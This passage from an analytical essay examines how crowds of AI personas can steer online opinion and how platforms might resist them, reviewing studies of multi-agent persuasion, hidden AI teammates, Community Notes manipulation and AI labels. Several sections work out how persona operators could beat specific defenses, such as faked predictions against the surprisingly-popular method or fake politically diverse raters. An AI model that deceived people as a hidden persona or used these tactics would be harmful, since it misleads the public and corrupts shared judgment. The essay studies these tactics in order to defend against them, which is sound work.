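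The agency may also have had other aims, such as spreading distrust. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, researchers at Clemson University explain how they recently measured one such effect. They followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. They think Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what people talk about. A survey of opinions could miss that entirely. Similarly, in the video service experiment, adding a film to the menu increased its rentals far more than moving it up a place.

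AI systems have become very good at persuading people in conversation. In a UK AI Security Institute study released in June 2026, with nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, AI models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Tadepalli argues there is no sign of such effects outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks turning this ability into real influence may be harder than it looks.

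Conversations of this kind are only indirect evidence about synthetic crowds. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A crowd of invented customers is mostly manipulation, because the main reason it offers is that many people agree, which the reader can't inspect.

DiResta concluded in October 2026 that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question. This reading of the field evidence seems right to me, but it is less reassuring than it may sound.

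To detect an effect, researchers have to compare people who saw the fake personas with similar people who did not, and platforms seldom publish the data needed to do that. X, for example, gave no figures for reach.

### When people know that the voices are AI

In experiments, researchers control who sees what, and most experiments with several AI voices have told participants that the voices were AI. They therefore don't imitate a synthetic crowd well, but they are a good way to test whether the number of voices matters when everyone knows that no people are behind them.

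In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), about 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every group heard the same arguments in the same order, regardless of how many agents presented them.

When three agents disagreed with participants, the participants' opinions moved towards the agents' position by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With a single agent, they moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people in that group moved further from the agents' position. The five-agent group was about seven years younger on average, but younger people were easier to influence in this study, so the age gap can hardly explain why the two extra agents added nothing. The number of agents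 made a difference on only one of the two topics, and with about 30 people in each group, the result needs replicating.

Unlike those questions of opinion, the questions in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) had right answers. The 348 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. After a first guess, each participant saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could then change their answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

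Three advisers led to better final answers than one on income (73.7 percent right against 70.6) and on dating (a median of 68 percent against 64), but not on reoffending. Five advisers brought no statistically significant improvement over one on any task. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. But the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped a good deal.

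Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with a panel's majority switched to the majority's answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, all agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three advisers, one dissents | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five advisers, all agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five advisers, one dissents | 74% | 38% | 42% |
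| Five advisers, two dissent | 30% | 21% | 28% |

In panels of five, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating. The drop on income could be chance.

People seem to have responded to the share of advisers who agreed. If advisers are independent and equally good, only the difference between the two counts should matter. Four against one is then as strong as three against none, and the majority would be right 93 percent of the time in both cases. But on all three tasks, people switched less often for four against one than for three against none. They also switched less often for three against two than for two against one, although the difference is one in both cases. If people treat posts the same way, an operator gains more by drowning out the few critics than by adding supporters to a crowd that is already large.

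This comparison has weaknesses. The panels of three and five had different participants, with about 30 people for each task and panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba also did not assign unanimity at random. The advisers agreed when the case looked clear to them, and people may have had better reasons to switch in those cases.

Unanimous panels also led people away from correct answers. When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it 21 percent of the time on income, 42 percent on reoffending and 32 percent on dating. When one adviser agreed with them, they kept it 60, 75 and 65 percent of the time. In a second part of the study, with 88 of the participants, the advisers had human faces, names and a chatty tone. People followed them no more than they followed the plain ones, so giving an AI human features seems to add little to its influence when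 everyone knows it is an AI.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how agreement develops over time. They had 127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States chat with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. In the third, the two supporters changed sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth. The paper does not specify what participants knew about the agents, but they probably knew the agents were AI, because they rated the agents' credibility.

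On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. They moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than people whose supporting agents changed sides, but that measure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who became surer of their original view. People facing unanimous opposition also heard more arguments against their view, a possible explanation that Song and colleagues' design had ruled out. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

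The agents that changed sides had a slower effect. By the end, the confidence of people who had watched them convert had risen 0.77 standard deviations more than that of people who had faced one steady dissenter. They may have taken each conversion as new evidence. Others found the switches suspicious. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly.

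Seeing one AI agent change its mind can make people easier to persuade. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI agent tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Most participants were joined by a second AI, which listened to the same advice and raised doubts. When the second AI was persuaded in the third of five turns, participants became more willing to accept the advice in that same turn, and their attitudes changed more overall. The change was largest among participants who had first had a friendly chat with the second AI. Participants were harder to persuade when the second AI was never convinced.

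These results are hard to explain as sensible use of evidence, at least where the agents added no new arguments. People knew the agents were machines, and anyone can set up five agents on one model as easily as one. Some of Song and colleagues' participants said they felt pressure to agree or wanted to belong to the group. Deutsch and Gerard's students had likewise conformed to answers shown by lamps that an accomplice controlled.

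A field experiment on Reddit gives a less worrying picture, though it tested something much simpler than a crowd. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave small awards to users for their posts and comments. Each award came from one of two accounts, either an openly labelled bot or one that appeared to belong to an ordinary person. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. The researchers had 2,442 observations, including those from a group that received nothing.

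None of the awards made users more active than users who received no award. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote slightly less over the next 12 hours, but this may be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. People sent more thank-you messages to the apparent human than to the bot, so they had noticed who was praising them, but this made no difference to how much they posted.

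### When people do not know

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in online groups of three without telling the other members. The 786 human participants worked on a creative, ethical or analytical task by text chat, then said whether each teammate was human or AI. They identified 32 percent of the AI teammates and 28 percent of the human teammates as AI, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing, and participants who knew more about AI did no better.

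In some groups both teammates were AI, so a person could be outnumbered by machines without realising it. The researchers told some agents to be supportive and others to be contrary. People trusted the contrary agents less (4.87 against 5.57 on a seven-point scale) but were no better at recognising them as AI. An operator's personas could therefore argue with real users without revealing that they are AI, although users might trust them less.

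A statistical classifier identified the AI from the chats in 95 percent of groups with two humans and one AI, while a random guess would be right a third of the time. It did just as well without response times. People had relied on speed, fluency and whether someone sounded scripted, which had little to do with who was an AI.

The classifier succeeded, but its task was easier than the review task the chatbots failed. It had a whole conversation to work from instead of a few sentences, and it was trained on labelled chats with the same kind of agent. It might do much worse with kinds of agent that were not in its training data. Still, the contrast between the two results suggests that a platform may be able to recognise a persona from its history even when no single post looks suspicious.

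Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden agents changed anyone's mind. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They set up five-by-five grids and gave each position a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, with slightly more statements for the claim than against it. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. One grid had only humans, one had equal numbers of humans and copies of the AI model Grok, and the rest had only copies of Grok. Nobody knew which statements came from an AI.

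The researchers scored each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral or mixed, and used the variance of these scores to measure how divided a grid was. With 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other, the variance started at about 0.99. It fell to 0.45 in the human grid, to an average of 0.36 in the AI grids and to 0.20 in the mixed grid, where the statements that denied a link disappeared.

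The researchers suggest that AI may help people with opposing views find common ground. But the same result could worry anyone who values minority views, because a grid is least divided when everyone repeats the same thing. The measure doesn't show whether agreement came from better information. The researchers ran the human grid and the mixed grid only once each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Since participants had to say what the group would accept, their answers don't show what they believed.

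The AI-only grids, which the researchers ran 21 times for each set of instructions, support a firmer conclusion. The final division averaged 0.57 when the instructions asked Grok for its own opinion and 0.36 when they asked for the group's likely view. Changing a line or two of instructions therefore changed how much the crowd agreed, even though its information about red meat stayed the same.

A direct test of the cascade model would hide AI personas in a sequential task where each person also has a private signal of known strength, and none of these studies does this. Such a test could reuse the urns, with participants drawing a ball and seeing a line of earlier guesses, some of them from AI personas that always named the same urn. One group would know what share of the guesses was fake, and the other would assume that every guess came from a person. Their answers would show how close real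 people come to the informed and the naive follower, whose error rates have so far only been calculated. The experimenters could then let the personas explain their guesses, to test whether invented reasons make a false run of guesses harder to resist.

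## Changing what people see and when they see it

A site that sells air purifiers may never learn which of its reviewers are real, but it controls whether visitors see other people's opinions before or after giving their own, whether they see a running total, and how opinions are combined into one score. Each of these choices affects some step of a cascade, and the site can change them without identifying anyone. Such changes were mostly proposed with honest crowds in mind, so each one also needs to be checked against an operator with many personas.

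### Asking for a private judgment first

The most direct way to preserve private signals is to record each person's judgment before she sees anyone else's. Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other volunteers forecast company earnings, tried this in 2015.

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) begins with a study of 2,147 earnings announcements, using logs that showed whether a user had opened the page with other people's forecasts. Users who had opened it gave less weight to their own information. Their forecasts were more accurate, but the average of everyone's forecasts was less accurate because errors in the early forecasts stayed in it.

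People who know little may be more likely to look at this information, so Da and Huang then had the site hide it from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. They matched each blind forecast with one that another user had made at about the same time with the page in view. The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate. Blind users could then see the page and revise their forecasts. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the Estimize average beat Wall Street's 64 percent of the time when users could not see each other's forecasts and 57 percent when they could. Estimize switched to blind forecasts in November 2015.

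In the purifier model, someone who decides without seeing the crowd is wrong about twice as often as a latecomer who follows it. But the site can count her blind answer in the total and then show her the crowd before she buys. The remaining drawback is the extra question, which many visitors will skip.

Blind answers also force the operator of a synthetic crowd to use many more personas, because two early fakes are no longer enough. If 10,000 real people answer blind and the purifier is bad, about 7,000 say no and 3,000 say yes, so the operator needs more than 4,000 personas to reverse the majority. This is a strong defence when each persona costs money, but it weakens as the price approaches zero.

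Averages of numbers are easier to move than majorities. The typical announcement in Da and Huang's data had about 16 forecasters. Adding one persona whose forecast was $1.70 above their average would raise the average by ten cents but hardly move the median.

### Letting the first buyers choose blind

If the visible choices are purchases, the site can't ask for a blind answer and show the crowd afterwards, because the purchase is the answer. It can instead hide its sales figures until a certain number of people have bought or declined. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) analyses this approach, in which the people who decide early serve as guinea pigs.

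Arithmetic with the purifier model gives an average of about 156 wrong choices when 1,000 people choose in an ordinary line. If the first 11 choose blind and everyone else then sees their choices, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 15.5 to about 5 percent, and the expected number of wrong choices falls to about 54. If the first 101 choose blind, about 30 of them choose wrongly, and practically nobody after them does. Only the guinea pigs are worse off under this arrangement, so a site might reasonably offer them a discount or free returns. Sgroi also considers the firm's side, and explains promotions as attempts to overcome the herd externality and raise sales.

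The scheme depends heavily on who the guinea pigs are. Suppose the purifier is bad and four of the first 11 are personas that always buy. If later buyers assume everyone is real, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 5 to 49 percent. The site therefore shouldn't give the early places to whoever arrives first. Filling them with customers chosen at random would keep the personas' share of those places close to their share of all customers.

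A site can also delay releasing its own information, such as a laboratory test. *Anti transparency* (2023), a theoretical paper, finds that releasing a public signal later does not hurt people far down the line and may help them, because the signal helps more once a cascade has formed. The magazine's purifier test followed the same pattern.

However, totals can mislead when information arrives late. Lu and colleagues simulated 50 users judging a news story in turn, with an AI label shown only to later users. When the label was much more reliable than one person's impression, everyone who saw it followed it. But if it appeared after the halfway point, the overall majority still reflected the earlier judgments, so an outsider reading the totals would see an opinion the crowd had since abandoned. A site could avoid this by starting a new count whenever important evidence arrives.

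### Counts, rankings and random order

Hiding a number achieves little if the site still sorts by it, since results from the Music Lab and the video service both suggest that an item's position itself affects what people choose.

*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) tested counts and position separately. In a computer lab, 1,107 participants, nearly all university students, chose up to two of ten American hits from 1968, which the researchers bought for them at €0.99 each. Some participants saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and a control group saw neither. The stars and counts had essentially no effect on which songs did well, although participants who saw them listened to more songs. But songs did better in some positions on the screen than in others, and choices also changed when participants had to scroll through a ranked list that showed three songs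 at a time.

These students had few songs and plenty of time, spending almost 17 minutes on average. Music Lab visitors had a much longer list and tried little of it, so both results can be right. Counts probably matter most when people can't or won't examine the options themselves. The list also combined ranking with scrolling, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Showing products in a random order to each visitor removes the advantage of position and gives dissenters a chance to find the better product, which van de Rijt's correction requires. But visitors then spend more time on bad products, including some that earlier customers had correctly rejected. A site could limit this by ranking most of the products on the page and filling the few remaining places at random.

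Random order also means that an operator has to fake listings instead of reviews. Fake reviews no longer move a purifier up the page, but each extra listing gives it another chance at a high place. If a shop carries 50 purifiers and the operator relists one under 50 more names, that purifier will fill about half of the random places.

### How much of the crowd to hide

Hiding the crowd's choices also discards any correct information they carry. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, varied how much ten simulated searchers could see of each other. One of ten locations held a treasure, which moved at random about once every hundred turns. In each turn a searcher visited the location it rated most likely to hold the treasure, and the others might see where it went but not what it found.

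| Chance of seeing each of the others' moves | Share of visits that found the treasure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 50% or more | about 10%, the same as guessing |

Searchers who saw too many moves all went to the same place and stayed there until the treasure happened to move to it. If every other searcher saw 30 percent of the moves, a searcher could not do better by seeing a larger or smaller share.

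How much of the crowd people should see depends on the setting. When the treasure never moved and the searchers could rule out an empty location for good, seeing everything was best, and 99 percent of visits succeeded. The searchers treated each move they saw as independent evidence, much as Eyster and Rabin's naive diners did. Hiding part of the crowd helps people who overcount its evidence, but it can hurt people who count correctly or can easily check for themselves.

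Showing people a random sample of reviews doesn't reduce the share that are fake. If 40 percent of a purifier's reviews are fake, about 40 percent of a random sample will be too.

### Reasons instead of totals

A total is uninformative partly because each purchase conveys so little information. Written reasons could fix this, because readers can see whether the tenth supporter adds anything to the first nine. In Wikipedia's administrator elections, for example, editors vote publicly over about a week and usually write a short explanation.

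Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, scored 198,275 of these votes from 2003 to 2013 for how much evidence each explanation contained. Voters later in the order offered less evidence and deferred more, often writing little more than "per above". The size of the lead did not explain this, but a voter's place in the order no longer made a difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for how much earlier voters had written. Late voters seem to have felt that others had already made the case.

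So people who give reasons still defer to others, but their reasons make the deference visible. A site could report, for example, that 80 people supported a candidate and 12 of them gave new evidence. Chen and colleagues found no sign that elections with more deference produced worse administrators, so the harm is in taking a large margin as proof that many people scrutinized the candidate. They scored the explanations with word lists and have not yet checked the scores against human readers. Some people who wrote "per above" may also have investigated thoroughly.

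Reasons take longer to read than totals, and bad reasons can still persuade. *Herd Behavior* (2025) reports that AI agents changed their answers to match other agents most often when they saw the others' reasons. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that showing reasons may not make a crowd more independent.

An AI persona can also write a reason as easily as it can cast a vote, as the fake reviews with invented details showed. Evidence that readers can check is a better defence. A link to a laboratory's own page about the purifier is equally useful whether an owner or a persona posted it, and a thousand copies of the link add nothing. But few owners have such evidence, and a site that counted only what readers could check would lose most of what ordinary customers know.

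### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong even when nobody sees anyone else's answer, if most people share the same mistaken impression. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method for correcting this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

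One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method picks it.

Suppose a famous brand makes a purifier. If the purifier is good, 90 percent of people have a favourable impression of it. If it is bad, 60 percent still do, because of the name. The two cases are equally likely beforehand, and everyone knows these figures. Someone with a favourable impression puts the probability that the purifier is good at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. She says yes and predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78 percent, of people will say yes. Someone with an unfavourable impression puts the probability at 20 percent, says no and predicts that 66 percent will say yes.

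| | Good purifier | Bad purifier |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Majority answer | yes | yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | yes | no |

The method gives no credit for popularity that everybody expected. It works only if people answer without seeing the running total, since anyone who has seen it can repeat it as their prediction. It also requires more of people than voting does, and it fails if they have little idea what others think.

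Personas can attack the method in two ways, because each gives an answer and a prediction. In the bad purifier example, if the personas say yes and predict 78 percent, as real people who say yes do, they must make up 37.5 percent of all responses to change the result. If they say yes and predict that nobody else will, they pull the average prediction down and need less than 12 percent. Using the median prediction instead of the average raises that only to about 17 percent.

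The method works better if real people know what share of the crowd is fake and allow for it in their predictions. Personas that imitate ordinary yes-sayers then fail at any share below 100 percent. Personas that predict zero still succeed when they make up about 15 percent of the crowd, so the method protects much less against personas designed to exploit it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

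Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, also considers more than the number of supporters. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and others rate the notes. Until March 2022, a majority was enough to publish a note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform then switched to a bridging rule, which requires support from people with different points of view. Meta, TikTok and Google now use similar systems.

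Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the rule. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system assumes that

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The system takes only the ratings as input and chooses the other numbers to fit them as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It infers each rater's viewpoint from her past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint mostly corresponds to political orientation. A note normally needs a helpfulness above 0.40 before the public sees it.

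If we hold the raters' numbers fixed and ignore the penalty, the system fits a straight line to a graph of ratings against raters' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness is the line's height at viewpoint 0, minus the rating the same raters would give an average note. Suppose 900 raters at viewpoint +0.5 call a note helpful (1) and 100 raters at −0.5 call it unhelpful (0). The line's height at viewpoint 0 is then 0.5. If these raters would give an average note 0.3, the helpfulness is 0.2, which is too low for the note to appear despite 90 percent approval. Another 9,000 approvals from the first side would not move the line. If both sides gave an average rating of 0.9 instead, the helpfulness would be 0.6 and the note could appear.

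The rule counts a like-minded group as fewer effective sources than it has members, because their errors are correlated, and requires agreement that a shared outlook can't explain. This is a sensible way to handle correlated voices, but it doesn't test whether a note is true. A correct note stays hidden if one side rejects it, and a mistake that both sides share can pass.

The main drawback is that most notes don't appear, and those that do tend to appear late. By January 2025, 7.9 percent of 1.85 million notes had reached helpful status, and 88 percent were still waiting for more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours for the notes that do appear, by which time most people have already seen the post. Since late 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings,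 according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

### Accounts that feign disagreement

The bridging rule stops a crowd of personas that all take the same side. It protects less well against personas that first take different sides and later agree, which a well-run synthetic crowd could do.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, measured this risk in simulations on real rating data. They assumed an operator's accounts had built up records that made them look politically diverse. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 31.6 percent of the notes below the publication threshold over it, since many were already close. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score below the median, the figure was up to 10.7 percent. Fewer than ten ratings were not enough to lift any note that the system had scored as clearly unhelpful. They estimated the cost at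 about $30 a note, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers.

X has since added a check in which it asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and recalculates the score from those ratings alone. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note doesn't appear. An operator can normally choose which notes its accounts rate, but it can't choose which accounts are sampled. If X asked 1 percent of contributors about each note, the operator would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

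The simulations left out X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. They also left out real users, who might vote a bad note down once it appeared, so the risk on X is probably lower than the percentages suggest. Still, sampling only stops the operator from choosing which notes its personas rate. If 20 percent of all contributors were personas, about 20 percent of the sample would be too.

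Suppressing a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters. When 5 to 20 percent of the raters coordinated, they could keep chosen helpful notes hidden. Even without coordination, once about 12 percent of raters marked down every note they thought helpful, only unhelpful notes appeared. Below that level, a filter removed most of the bad raters because they disagreed with the consensus, but a larger group shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter.

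With a realistic number of ratings per note, more than 40 percent of helpful notes stayed hidden in every condition of these simulations, even when all the raters were honest. Only 1.3 percent stayed hidden when every rater rated every note, so the scarcity of ratings seems to be a large part of the problem. *Needs More Ratings* adds that nobody has yet worked out formally what bridging guarantees. Researchers therefore have to find its weaknesses by testing, and the operators of synthetic crowds can run the same tests because X publishes the code and the ratings.

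### Giving people different AI judgments

Platforms sometimes create the shared source themselves by showing everyone the same AI label on a story. Lu and colleagues tested two remedies in a simulation of 60 users whose own impressions were right 70 percent of the time. In the first, each user got a separate AI judgment, with errors independent of the others'. In the second, everyone saw the same AI judgment, but an expert who was always right stepped in if the crowd took unusually long to settle.

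Slow agreement is a clue that the AI's label is wrong, because users' own impressions conflict with a wrong label. When the AI is less reliable than the users, a cascade starts on average at the third judgment or a little later. On average, it starts about half a judgment later if the AI is wrong than if it is right.

The most realistic simulation mixed users who gave the AI too little weight (60 percent) with users who gave it too much (40 percent).

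| | Crowd right, same AI judgment for all | Crowd right, separate AI judgments | Recovery from AI errors, same judgment | Recovery from AI errors, separate judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 85% of the time | 85% | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| AI right 60% of the time | 77% | 88% | 55% | 83% |

Expert review helped least where a shared label did the most damage. With the more accurate AI, it raised the recovery rate only from 19 to 31 percent, because users who trusted the AI too much made the crowd agree quickly and the expert stepped in just 13 percent of the time. When everyone gave the AI little weight, the crowd recovered from about 70 percent of the AI's errors with expert review.

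The case for separate judgments assumes they are independent, but real models' judgments are far from independent. If sixty models shared errors as much as the three leading ones that Hossain and colleagues tested, they would be worth fewer than two independent models. A platform that spread its users across several companies' models would gain something, but probably nothing close to the 99 percent in the simulation. Two people looking at the same story might also see opposite labels, which could make users distrust all the labels.

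Neither remedy removes fake judgments from the record. Personas can even prevent expert review by agreeing quickly, since only slow agreement triggers it. A platform could counter this by also sending the expert a random sample of the stories on which the crowd agreed quickly, though this would take more of the expert's time.

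## Disclosing who is behind a voice

A site could also tell the air purifier shopper that someone wrote a review with AI, that no person runs an account, that a group of accounts acts together, or what share of the reviews is probably fake. People tend to call all of these disclosures "AI labels", but a shopper can use each one differently.

### What a follower can do with each disclosure

Suppose private signals are right 70 percent of the time and half of all reviewers are personas that always say yes. A follower who knows this gives a yes 32 percent as much weight as a no.

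Labels on AI-written text can easily mislead a shopper. Suppose half of all reviews are fake, and the operator's personas write them with AI without disclosing it. If 40 percent of real owners also use AI but disclose it, every labelled review comes from a real person, and the fake share of the unlabelled ones rises to 62.5 percent. A shopper who distrusts labelled reviews would ignore the only ones she could be sure were real. If the site could instead label every AI-written review, the unlabelled reviews would all be real and 71 percent of the labelled ones would be fake. She therefore needs to know who applies the labels before she can use them.

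Labels on accounts help more, because the weight of a yes depends on the share of accounts that are fake. If the site labels every persona, the shopper can ignore them all, and each remaining yes regains its full weight. If it labels only 80 percent of them, personas make up about 17 percent of the unlabeled accounts, and a yes counts for 0.69. Each unlabeled persona is then about twice as persuasive as before, but there are only a fifth as many, so their combined weight falls by more than half.

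That assumes she knows the labels miss some fakes. If she takes a missing label as proof of a real person, she gives each unlabeled fake full weight. If she was discounting correctly before, adding labels then increases the fakes' influence over her unless the labels catch at least 68 percent of the fakes.

If a site discloses that 600 of 1,000 reviews come from accounts that act together, a reader should count the 600 as one source at most. She doesn't need to know whether people or machines run the accounts. She also can't infer from the disclosure how many people are behind them, because real people can act together too, as neighbours do when they campaign against a factory. She learns only that the 600 reviews aren't independent.

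An estimate of the fake share can turn a naive follower into an informed one, even though it doesn't identify which voices are fake. When half the voices are fake, a bad purifier's chance of a yes cascade falls from 77.5 to 27.5 percent if followers learn that figure and use it. Even a rough estimate that 20 to 50 percent of reviews are fake would help the reader who saw 79 percent positive reviews, because it would rule out a bad purifier with 70 percent fake reviews. Honest owners gain less, since readers still can't tell which reviews are theirs.

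### Labels on text

Most experiments have tested the first kind of disclosure. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

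The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large effect of the label is unlikely. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. People had noticed the label, since 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

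The result doesn't show that labels would be useless on reviews. These messages were arguments, which a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote them. But a review that claims two years of running a purifier without trouble is useful only if somebody actually did so. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound personal and human. The wording "expert AI model" may also have made the AI seem more credible.

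AI labels can change what people think of a text without changing their position on its subject. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page. A note that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The note also made people less interested in learning more, but it didn't measurably change their support for the policy. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology may account for some of it.

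Lin and Zhang (2026) report a worse result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They asked 433 people in China to rate eight short science posts, half of them false, with AI labels assigned at random. The label made the true posts less credible and the false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that people already found believable and false ones that people mostly didn't, so the label may have just made readers less sure of their first impression either way. GPT-4 had written all eight posts, so the "AI-generated" label was accurate wherever it appeared but didn't help readers tell true posts from false ones.

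News organisations face a related problem when they disclose more. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed notes about AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their subscriptions, even though those readers had said they preferred the detail. Operators who don't disclose avoid these losses, which puts honest publishers at a disadvantage.

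### Posts that carry no label

When a platform labels only some items, people may believe the unlabeled ones more. Researchers call this the implied truth effect when the labels are fact-checks. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for the same effect with AI labels in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Their 877 German participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and said whether each event had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

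Both labels lowered an image's perceived authenticity by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The unlabelled images' perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. If both effects stayed the same size however many images were labelled, a platform would have to label about 17 percent of its AI images before the labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images overall.

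Most of the gain in perceived authenticity may have gone to the real photographs, which would be a benefit. The increase was significant for real photographs but smaller and not significant for unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to show reliably whether the two differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the effect. The effect is probably real but small, at least for images.

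People also become suspicious when they know that AI made some of what they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and others with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Review pages increasingly contain such a mix.

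People can suspect each other of using AI even when nobody is. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) had 680 Americans hold online discussions in groups of five. In the groups without AI tools, participants believed that 13.8 percent of the members were using them.

### Labels on accounts and counts

Reddit's community guidelines for automated accounts, known as the "Bottiquette", ask developers to put "bot" in the username. Oda and colleagues did this in their field experiment with awards, and the labelled account also introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients thanked the apparent human more often than the bot. They also wrote to the human more often after praise for their reasoning than after a lottery win, so they cared why a person had picked them out. This fits the idea that labelling an account as a bot takes away the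 social value of its approval, but the awards weren't evidence about anything the recipients had to decide.

Tests of labels on counts are harder to find, and counts don't always have much influence. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw headlines with no, low, medium or high numbers of likes, shares and comments, and the level had no reliable effect on how accurate they thought the headlines were. A warning about fake likes would have had little to correct. The Music Lab, where download counts did influence people, would suit a direct test. Researchers could show visitors inverted counts and tell half of them that about 50 percent of the downloads were fake.

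### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Labeling AI personas depends on someone detecting them or their operators disclosing them. Proof of personhood instead lets real people show that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage version meant to preserve anonymity.

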